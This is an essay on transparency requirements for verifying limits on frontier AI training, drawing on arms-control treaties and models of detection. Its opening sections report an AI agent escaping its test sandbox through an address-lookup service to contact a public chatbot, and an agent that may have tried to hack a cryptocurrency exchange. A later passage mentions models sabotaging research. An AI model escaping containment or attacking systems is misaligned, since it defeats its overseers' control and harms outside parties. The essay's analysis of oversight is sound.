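# Transparency requirements as a means of compliance in AI and arms control agreements

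## Restricting AI development and the problem of knowing who complies

Transparency requirements are rules that oblige parties to an agreement, or companies subject to a law, to disclose information about their activities. In arms control, they help one state judge whether another is keeping to a weapons limit. Campaigners have called for limits on the development of advanced AI since 2023, and in 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies joined them in calling for a slower pace. Such limits raise the same difficulty as limits on weapons, because a party that holds back needs some reason to believe that the others are holding back too.

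A voluntary halt in September 2026 illustrates how little outsiders can see. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped training its most capable models after an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, escaped its sandbox, the closed-off environment where the company tests unreleased systems. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent had no internet access but could reach a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

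Most of what the public knows about the halt comes from OpenAI itself. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, summarises the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November and an earlier incident report. Monitoring software flagged the agent within 15 minutes on 20 September, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

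Even the starting date is hard for outsiders to establish. The public first heard of the halt on Friday 25 September, and Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dated the decision to that day, but OpenAI may have stopped the work on the 20th and announced it five days later. Accounts of the scope also differ. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that "all inference" (running models, as opposed to training them) had stopped for the most capable models. The Chinese business daily 北京商报 (2026), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, reported a halt to training, evaluation and inference with tools, in internal research only. ChatGPT and the service through which programmers use OpenAI's models continued as usual.

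OpenAI had already taken a narrower pause that summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold afterwards, while smaller runs went ahead. In August, OpenAI's rival Anthropic said it needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But 北京商报 later reported that Anthropic had also suspended "non-essential" training, though only Anthropic could say which training was essential.

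Anyone who wanted to confirm the September halt would first have needed a definition of the most capable models and a rule for whether a small experiment counts as training. They would also have needed a complete list of the data centres where OpenAI can train, including rented ones, and a record of what the machines there did between the two dates. They would have needed a reason to trust that record, for instance because an inspector had collected it. Electricity use alone would have proved little, because customers were still using ChatGPT and the company could have switched idle machines to serving them.

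That week an outside research firm, Transluce, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about the matter. An agent that attacks a website leaves traces on somebody else's server, where outsiders may find them, but an ordinary training run leaves no such traces.

### Compute, and why it is easier to count than ideas or staff

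Many proposals for limiting AI development attach the limit to compute, the computing power that goes into training and running models. A developer trains a model by passing huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, its parameters, until it predicts the data well. Later stages reward it for completing tasks. One such process from start to finish is a training run, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it takes. For the first stage, learning from text, engineers use a rule of thumb:

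training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text

where a piece is a word or part of a word. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion pieces therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The same total can also be calculated from the hardware. An AI chip is a processor that performs very many of these operations at once. Nvidia's H100, a common chip, performs about 10¹⁵ a second at its peak, and a real training run might achieve 40 percent of that. Ten thousand H100s working for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) then deliver 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a report is honest, this figure should roughly match the one that the rule of thumb gives from the model and its data. The rule fits reinforcement learning less well, since much of the compute there goes into generating attempts at a task.

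Advanced chips are easier to monitor than ideas or staff. A better training method can be sent in an email, and two teams can discover it independently. Staff can be counted, but a headcount is little help in determining what people are working on, and AI models now do part of the research. Chips are expensive physical goods made by a few manufacturers, and tens of thousands of them in one place need a large building, cooling and a power supply, all of which are hard to hide.

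Counting chips shows how much computing capacity exists but not how it is used, since the same chip can train a model in the morning and run one for customers in the afternoon. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, so a fixed limit on FLOP constrains them less each year.

### Disclosure, declaration, verification and compliance

If a law had ordered the halt that OpenAI chose for itself, the company's posts and its November document would still be disclosures, meaning information it gave out about its own activities. A declaration is a formal disclosure that a law or treaty requires in a set form and at a set time. In this case, it might be due on 21 September and list every data centre, the chips in each, the training runs in progress and the hour at which each run stopped. Verification is a check by someone else that the declaration is correct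 and complete. Inspectors would compare the entries with the machines' logs and look for data centres the company had left off the list, which is usually harder. Compliance means that training actually stopped and did not resume.

If OpenAI had let one run continue until 25 September and declared it accurately, it would have met its duty to report but still broken the halt. A company that stopped every run and filed nothing would have kept to the halt without giving anyone else a way to know it. Transparency is the broader term. It means how much outsiders can see of what a party is doing, whether from its disclosures or by other means such as Transluce's detective work.

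A declaration may be read by the public, a regulator or the other parties to an agreement. The public, including journalists, customers and independent researchers, sees only what a company or government is willing to publish. A regulator can receive confidential information that a company would never publish, such as the design of a training run, and can demand more if it has the legal powers. The other parties may be rival companies or states. In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, called on the laboratories to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. Condon reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers. Rivals have the most reason to doubt a declaration and also the most to gain from any secrets in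 it. Arms control specialists call this the transparency-security trade-off, because monitoring good enough to show compliance may also expose what a state needs to keep secret.

### The restrictions under discussion

The most sweeping restriction is a moratorium, a halt to a defined kind of development. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's best model at the time. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had signed it when ITPro published *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. The leading laboratories did not pause. The institute later demanded a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, in a letter that had over 50,000 signatories when the Center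 for AI Safety reported on it in its newsletter. Such a ban needs an international agreement, because a ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

Other restrictions let work continue within limits. A cap on training runs forbids any single run above a set number of FLOP. A cap on research compute limits how much of its computing power a company may use to make models more capable. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers a version of the research cap. A company might have to devote at least 70 percent of its compute to serving outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety work whose code and results it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. The paper would enforce a temporary pause by raising the customers' share to 100 percent, which turns the rule into a moratorium.

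A deployment lag is a required wait before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. Lifland and colleagues suggest a wait of perhaps nine months, and add that it would delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has in mind perhaps 60 to 90 days.

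Requiring approval before training would make a developer show that a run is safe enough to start or continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the company's September halt, supports requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Lifland and colleagues would go further and have independent assessors estimate the danger, with the government setting a maximum, such as a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. They regard this as the best scheme if a government runs it well, but concede that risk estimates are subjective, which leaves more room for official malice or incompetence than a rule about compute does.

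### Who is calling for a slower pace

Until 2026, calls to restrict AI development came mostly from people outside the companies. On 28 July of that year, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Pacing means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of capability. The signers, who soon numbered more than 1,200, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

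Two of their admissions bear directly on disclosure. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI development across the whole frontier (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and they acknowledged that no single laboratory can realistically slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened the second problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from restraint but each fears being the only one to show it. Reliable information about the others would ease that fear, but it would not remove the commercial reward for cheating.

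In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He thought an extra year or two would help. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, who now runs an AI company himself, backed the call. Altman also promised to follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with access like an employee's.

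*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still considers a general stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His position is therefore fairly different from the Future of Life Institute's, though newspapers often report the two together.

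### The case against

Axios reported in December 2026 in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has bent to its own advantage. The charge has some merit, because reporting duties burden a newcomer more than a company with billions in revenue, and a firm that helps to design the form knows which figures will make it look good. Musk invites the same suspicion, since he signed the 2023 letter and founded the AI company xAI in the same year. The charge is less convincing against other supporters, since state legislators and the Future of Life Institute sell no models, and the 2023 letter would have stopped the market leaders first. Whether a particular scheme protects incumbents depends on whom it binds and who checks compliance, which readers can find in its text.

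Many opponents worry more about China. Trump told reporters in September that the United States is not going to be "putting on brakes", because it leads China and means to stay ahead. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused American companies of "fearmongering" and said that his country had no plans to slow down, although White also reports a warning from China's minister of state security that AI could threaten the Communist Party. Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. That is true only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying. To the extent that China can advance on its own, a limit on American companies alone would reduce the United States' lead, and American officials would want firm evidence of Chinese restraint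 before they accepted it.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, objects to a slowdown on different grounds. He wants the benefits of AI to spread faster and does not want a handful of entities to control the technology. Yet he supports independent safety evaluators, so some people who are reluctant to slow AI development still favor outside scrutiny.

### What binds developers in December 2026

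No binding limit on training AI models appears to be in force in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), the main proposals in the US Congress, some of which would let the government block dangerous models, had not become law. OpenAI has a written policy to "halt further development" when a model reaches its highest level of risk, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) describes this policy as a voluntary commitment. The European Union's AI Act does require frontier developers to adopt a policy of this type, but that requirement falls well short of a limit on training.

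Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and American officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, as Fortune reported. Such measures govern who may use a finished model, and outsiders can check them fairly easily by seeing whether the model is on offer. The same is true of OpenAI's decision on 28 September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. A company official told Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had also halted training at the time, and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI itself judged when it had met that condition, and by its own account it ended the halt three days later.

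## How disclosure can keep parties to an agreement

When OpenAI resumed training in October, no rival had promised to stop in return, so little depended on whether outsiders believed its account. In an agreement, each party's restraint would depend partly on what it could learn about the others. Information can support compliance by reassuring parties that others are keeping to the terms, making cheating easier to detect, giving publics and investors grounds to act, and revealing which parties want to comply but lack the means.

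### Four routes from information to compliance

Reassurance matters most to a party that would rather hold back than race, provided that its rivals hold back too. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In this model, the parties face the same choice repeatedly, so information about past behaviour lets each of them hold back when the others have done so. However, the other side must be able to judge that information for itself.

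Compliance may not reassure the other parties to an agreement if they cannot check it. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes how the Reagan administration tested parts of a planned missile defence in space in the 1980s, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, as Congress read it, banned tests of "components". A special legal unit reviewed each test and cleared items that were too weak, or otherwise unable, to work as components. The lawyers applied their rules conscientiously, but the government kept the rules secret, and the Soviet Union could not necessarily observe the design limits that made a test acceptable. The United States may well have complied without reassuring anyone. Rivals would have much the same difficulty checking an AI developer that judged its own work against a private definition of "training run".

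Disclosure can also deter violations. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) quotes another 1993 text in which the Chayeses argue that a high probability of discovery "reduces the expected benefits" of a violation, and so deters it whether or not a sanction follows. This is plausible where a violation takes a long time to bring benefits, because the other parties can adjust before it does. American officials under President Carter meant something similar by "adequate verification". They wanted to identify significant attempts at evasion in time to respond effectively, and accepted that they might miss small ones.

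A party may care what the public and investors think, even though they are not parties to the agreement. Carnegie and Carson report in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that research on human rights has typically found that condemnation moves a state towards compliance, though it sometimes provokes a backlash at home. A company that broke a training limit might lose customers, staff or shareholders. This pressure depends on the audience wanting the limit kept, and investors in an AI developer might expect to earn more from a successful secret training run than they would lose in the scandal if it were exposed. Downs and colleagues describe a similar problem in trade, where political leaders give in to an industry that wants protection whenever its support is worth more to them than the votes they lose by doing so.

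Finally, some parties fail to comply because they cannot. Chayes and Chayes think that states seldom violate a treaty on purpose. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or expertise to carry it out, or the changes take time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met the requirement to report their use of these chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. The treaty's staff could therefore use the missing reports to see where assistance was needed. Under an AI agreement, a government could more plausibly claim that it is unable to set up an inspectorate, or find out what private firms within its borders own, than a company could claim that it is unable to count the tens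 of thousands of AI chips it runs.

### Shallow promises and the case for enforcement

Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally mean to keep their treaties, though they admit that nobody can prove it. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, so they look for other ways to improve compliance. Downs and colleagues object that a good record may only mean that the promises were easy to keep. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes, even with little rehearsal, because it plays only simple music. They judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

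Several well-known treaties required little that their parties would not have done anyway. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. Most of the early cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. Trade commitments did become more demanding, and enforcement grew with them. A country that lost a dispute under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade could block the ruling, but under its successor, the World Trade Organization, a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it.

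The hardest cases for Downs and colleagues to explain are the nuclear and conventional arms treaties at the end of the Cold War, which required steep cuts without providing for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say how many weapons the Soviet Union would have kept without the treaties. That may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if its defenders can set aside the cases that fit it worst. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

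The political scientist Ronald Mitchell's study of oil tankers offers some evidence that transparency can improve compliance. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule made violations easier to detect, because an official in port can see a tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Because both changes came together, it is unclear how well the visible tanks would have worked without the threat of detention.

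For AI, the need for enforcement depends largely on how much an agreement changes what parties would otherwise do. A cap set above the largest training run anyone plans would need little enforcement and achieve little. The research cap that Lifland and colleagues propose, with its 5 percent limit, would almost certainly require large changes.

Downs and colleagues also illustrate the argument with a numerical example. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them, although each would gain by cheating. To sustain a cut of 5 percent, each must threaten to suspend the agreement for two periods after a violation. Even a threat to suspend it forever can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but more demanding treaties can be harder to sustain in general, because the temptation to cheat can rise faster than the benefits.

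### How much detection is enough

AI developers cannot see each other's training runs the way countries can see each other's tariffs, so a game-theoretic model of an AI agreement has to include the chance of detection. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth c to a party in each period, compared with having no agreement. Cheating adds g in the period when it happens. The others detect it with probability p, and if they do, the agreement ends and the party receives nothing more from it. The party values a payoff in the next period at d times the same payoff now, where d is between 0 and 1.

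A party that always complies receives

c + cd + cd² + … = c / (1 − d)

Everything after the current period is worth cd / (1 − d), and this is what a cheater puts at risk. Cheating gains g for certain and loses that future with probability p, so compliance pays when

p × cd / (1 − d) ≥ g

or, rearranged,

p ≥ g(1 − d) / (cd)

A party that plans to cheat in every period faces the same threshold. With c = 1 and g = 3, a patient party with d = 0.9 complies if the chance of detection is at least 0.33. At d = 0.7 the threshold is about 1.29, which no probability can reach, so the party cheats even if it is certain to be caught. With these payoffs, the same is true of any party whose d is below 0.75.

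A company's d can be low even if its managers are not short-sighted, because d also reflects the chance that the agreement will no longer matter in the next period. A developer that expects somebody to build decisive AI within two or three years, or that may run out of money before then, has good reason to give little weight to the later benefits of restraint.

More frequent checks can help such a party to comply. If its annual discount factor d is 0.7, annual checks cannot deter it. But if the gain from cheating builds up steadily, a month of cheating brings in only about a twelfth of the annual gain, while discovery still ends all later benefits of the agreement. With a monthly discount factor of about 0.97, the threshold falls to a 9 percent chance of catching the cheater at each monthly check.

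In a race, however, the gain may arrive all at once. If one secret training run delivers the whole gain of 3 within a month, the threshold for monthly checks is twelve times as high, about 1.09, so even certain detection at the end of the month would not deter this party. The run of 10,000 H100s calculated earlier took 100 days, so a developer could start and finish it between two annual reports. To be useful, reports have to arrive during a run, because once it has finished, the developer has the model, and the other parties can end the agreement but cannot easily take the advantage away.

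Detection deters violations only if the other parties act on it, and they often hesitate to end an agreement because doing so hurts them too. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of the country. The United States complained for years and tied further arms control to the issue, but it never seriously considered withdrawing, according to Chayes and Chayes. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. American patience worked in this case, but a party that counts on such patience is harder to deter. If the others act on only half of the violations they detect, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.67.

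A penalty, by contrast, lowers the required chance of detection. Suppose a cheater who is caught loses the agreement's benefits and also pays a fine of 3, equal to its gain from cheating. With annual checks and d = 0.7, the required chance falls from 1.29, which is impossible, to 0.56. This supports Downs and colleagues' view that when parties give little weight to the future, better disclosure cannot replace a penalty that takes effect soon. For a fast race, this is their most important point.

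False alarms make an agreement worth less to a compliant party, so a higher detection rate is needed to keep it honest. If a party with d = 0.9 faces a 5 percent risk in each period that the others will wrongly accuse it and end the deal, the required rate rises from 33 to about 53 percent. A monitoring system prone to false alarms can therefore weaken an agreement even if it catches many cheaters.

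### What monitoring gives away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, are more optimistic about detection but more pessimistic about its drawbacks. In their model, one state may arm itself, while another watches and can respond by arming too or by going to war. They show that if monitoring revealed only whether the first state was arming, some level of monitoring would support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of any arming at once and could react as it would have without a deal, so signing would not put it at a military disadvantage.

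This seems to contradict the finding that no detection rate suffices at d = 0.7, but the two results rest on different assumptions about timing. Coe and Vaynman assume short periods, so a cheater can gain little before the other side reacts, as with the monthly checks on a gain that builds up steadily. They also assume that everyone learns immediately when a state succeeds in arming, because the state wants to use its new strength in bargaining. This second assumption fits AI less well, since a developer might prefer to keep a powerful new model secret and use it for its own research.

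Disclosure can make a state less secure, because an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, a workable deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it learns than keep to the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, no agreement is possible. A state can avoid the problem only if the other side can already see enough with its own spies and satellites.

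Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's three cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which had been in charge of concealing the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the Special Security Office also protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show Iraqi officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide.

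Coe and Vaynman believe that without this trade-off the inspections would have succeeded and prevented the 2003 war. This claim is harder to accept than their account of Iraq's motives, because it assumes that Washington would have left Saddam in power once it was satisfied about the weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could follow its progress. A country could quickly turn conscripts and civilian aircraft into an army and an air force, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its stocks of war material were. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

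Downs and colleagues judge the naval treaties less favorably. Two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. The two accounts are compatible because the treaties still achieved what they needed to. They held down the number of large warships for over a decade, and an extra 20 percent on one cruiser did not undo that. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon matters much less under the higher limit. For the same reason, a moratorium on large training runs would need closer monitoring than a cap that allowed each developer several.

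Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites that had meanwhile made missile silos easy to count. Satellites could miss medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, so banning those missiles required inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials came to realise that they could not accept such inspections at their own factories either. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections, which placed inspectors at one missile plant and used a sensor to show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

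That sensor provided the answer to one question and revealed little else. A trusted third party could in principle do the same by looking at everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. Such an arrangement can fail if a rival places spies among the inspectors, as Iraq's experience shows. An AI developer that admitted an outside assessor would similarly worry about its trade secrets.

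### Dual-use technology and the place of AI compute

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some and not others. Political scientists have compared 24 military technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, and trace much of the difference to two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. When this is hard, states need more monitoring to detect a violation. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When use is widespread, monitoring discloses more, because inspectors who come to check one thing see many others.

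| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

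Nuclear technology shows how the two properties interact. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so only inspectors can tell what it is doing. But inspecting a nuclear site reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, and most states have accepted inspectors there. Satellites became much harder to control by agreement once they were both versatile and widespread. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could disclose too much about American systems.

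This comparison also suggests that the 1972 missile talks may have succeeded because military missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets. By then the superpowers were putting military missiles into underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. Satellites improved at about the same time, and it is hard to say which change mattered more.

The pattern is suggestive, but only five technologies fall into the worst group, and politics could explain some of the failures. Even the exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

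AI as a whole seems to be among the technologies for which disclosure works worst, because military AI looks much like civilian AI from outside, and access to its inner workings could expose secrets in many other systems. States could instead regulate how they use AI and leave its development alone. Use is easier to observe, but others would learn of a violation only after the damage is done, whereas a limit on development is meant to prevent that damage.

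The comparison does not test limits on compute directly, because it left out components of weapons, such as microprocessors. Large clusters of advanced AI chips resemble warships in that they have many uses but are hard to hide, so parties could monitor a limit on the number of chips. A limit on how companies use their chips is closer to the failed bans on anti-satellite weapons, because a monitor would need records from inside data centres that also hold customers' data, the developer's models and perhaps government work. A cap on the number of chips should therefore be easier to monitor than a cap on research compute, unless engineers can build something like the missile sensor that shows what kind of work a chip is doing and nothing more.

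### When publicity weakens an agreement

Carnegie and Carson argue that making a violation public can do harm even when it exposes no secrets. When parties learn that others are cheating, they may conclude that the rule is weaker than they thought and that breaking it would do little damage to their reputations. Carnegie and Carson call this the pessimism mechanism. In the threat mechanism, a party learns of a specific violation that endangers it and breaks the rule to protect itself. Unlike tax evasion, a neighbour's secret nuclear weapons programme has this effect.

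A well-informed state that wants the agreement to survive has a reason to hide some violations. In Carnegie and Carson's model, it hides a violation if pressure would not make the violator stop and other parties would copy the violation. Otherwise, it publicises the violation.

The evidence for this model comes from 13 nuclear programmes that the United States knew more about than most other countries did. The United States concealed what it knew in five cases (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990) and shared it in eight, which fits the model. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Arab states would seek weapons or Soviet protection, and that countries further away would be less likely to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, then the president's national security adviser, wrote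 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, President Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the weapons secret. American officials also thought that Brazil would resist pressure, but its neighbour Argentina seemed unlikely to respond by building a bomb, and they did not hide the Brazilian programme.

The documents are good evidence of what American officials believed, but not of whether they were right, because nobody knows how many states would have sought weapons if Washington had announced what it knew about Israel. Concealment may also lead other parties to suspect that the enforcer is hiding violations, and they may stop taking its silence as evidence of compliance. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less freedom to choose what it discloses, such as an international organisation, might reduce this problem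 in some circumstances.

The threat mechanism would probably be strong in AI. If one developer secretly resumed training during a moratorium, an immediate public announcement could lead the others to resume within days, before anyone could stop the first. Telling a regulator first might prevent that, but the other developers would have to trust the regulator to act. They would have more reason to trust it if the agreement set how long the regulator could keep a violation from them.

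## What happened when states declared their weapons

Governments have declared weapons to one another for decades, under arrangements that range from filling in a voluntary form to letting inspectors count the warheads on a missile. Five of these arrangements have run long enough to judge: the New START nuclear treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Arms Trade Treaty and the UN Register of Conventional Arms. New START comes closest to what rival AI powers would need, because its two parties deeply distrusted each other. It is also the only one of the five in which the parties stopped exchanging data while the limits stayed in force.

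### What the United States and Russia told each other

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, took effect in February 2011 and gave the United States and Russia seven years to come under three limits. Each could deploy at most 1,550 warheads, on at most 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and could own at most 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. Each missile counted as the number of warheads it carried, but each bomber counted as one warhead regardless of its load. Russian bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons, though crews could load them quickly (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*). The official warhead total therefore partly reflected the counting rule for bombers instead of the number of warheads deployed.

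The United States had to cut much more than Russia to meet the limits. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States had 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers the day the treaty took effect, and 1,124 launchers in all. Russia had 1,537 warheads on 521 deployed missiles and bombers, and 865 launchers in all. Russia was already below two of the limits and had to give up only 65 launchers, while the United States had to cut 250 warheads and 324 launchers. Both countries met the deadline. By the test of depth that Downs and colleagues apply, Russia's promise was fairly shallow at first, though it did stop Russia from building its forces back up.

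Every March and September, the United States and Russia exchanged databases of their nuclear forces. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) lists the warhead figures in each database: the overall total, the numbers on land-based and on submarine missiles, and the number at each base. Between these updates, each side notified the other when a missile moved or went into storage. If a submarine went in for long repairs and the crew took the warheads off its missiles, those warheads were no longer counted. The two countries could also exchange telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, for up to five launches a year. A joint commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year to deal with problems.

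Inspectors then checked samples of the data. The treaty allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, according to a fact sheet from NTI (2021), a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. Inspectors could check warheads in up to ten of them. When they arrived at a base, the hosts declared how many warheads were on each missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads themselves.

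Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but it makes large-scale cheating risky. Suppose a country has 500 missiles and secretly puts one extra warhead on a tenth of them. The chance that ten random checks find at least one false figure is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The country would take this risk to gain 50 extra warheads, about 3 percent of the limit. If it put an extra warhead on half of its missiles, it would gain 250, but a year of inspections would have only about a one in a thousand chance of missing the fraud. If it cheated on only ten missiles, inspectors would have an 18 percent chance of finding out in a given year, and the ten warheads would hardly matter. These figures are only a rough guide, because real inspectors do not choose missiles at random and intelligence may help them choose well.

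Satellite photographs can show how many silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. The State Department valued the declarations and inspections because they supplied information that American surveillance alone could not. Satellite photographs of a data centre would likewise show the building but not what happens inside it.

The public learned very little from these exchanges. Reif and Estanislau (2011), in *The Importance of Nuclear Transparency*, report that the Obama administration told the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen that "all exchanges are classified". Under START I, an earlier treaty, the United States had released much longer documents on request, and Kristensen said outsiders could use them to monitor compliance. When the governments published their first New START totals, Kristensen, in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, complained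 that they came to "just six numbers". Analysts could still estimate from the totals how many warheads Russia kept on each type of missile.

### Russia stops reporting

The system broke down in stages. Both governments halted inspections in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States wanted to resume them in 2022, but Russia refused an American inspection that August. Russia still sent its September data, declaring 1,549 warheads, one fewer than the limit, on 540 missiles and bombers. On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. A week later Russia stopped sending data and notifications, but it promised to keep to the numerical limits.

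According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Putin wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and wanted France and Britain, which also have nuclear weapons, to take part in future talks. These demands had little to do with how the treaty worked. Withholding data let Russia apply pressure without spending money or committing itself to an arms race. A government in an AI agreement might likewise stop reporting over a trade dispute or a war while still keeping to the agreed limit, and the other parties would then have to decide how seriously to take the missing reports.

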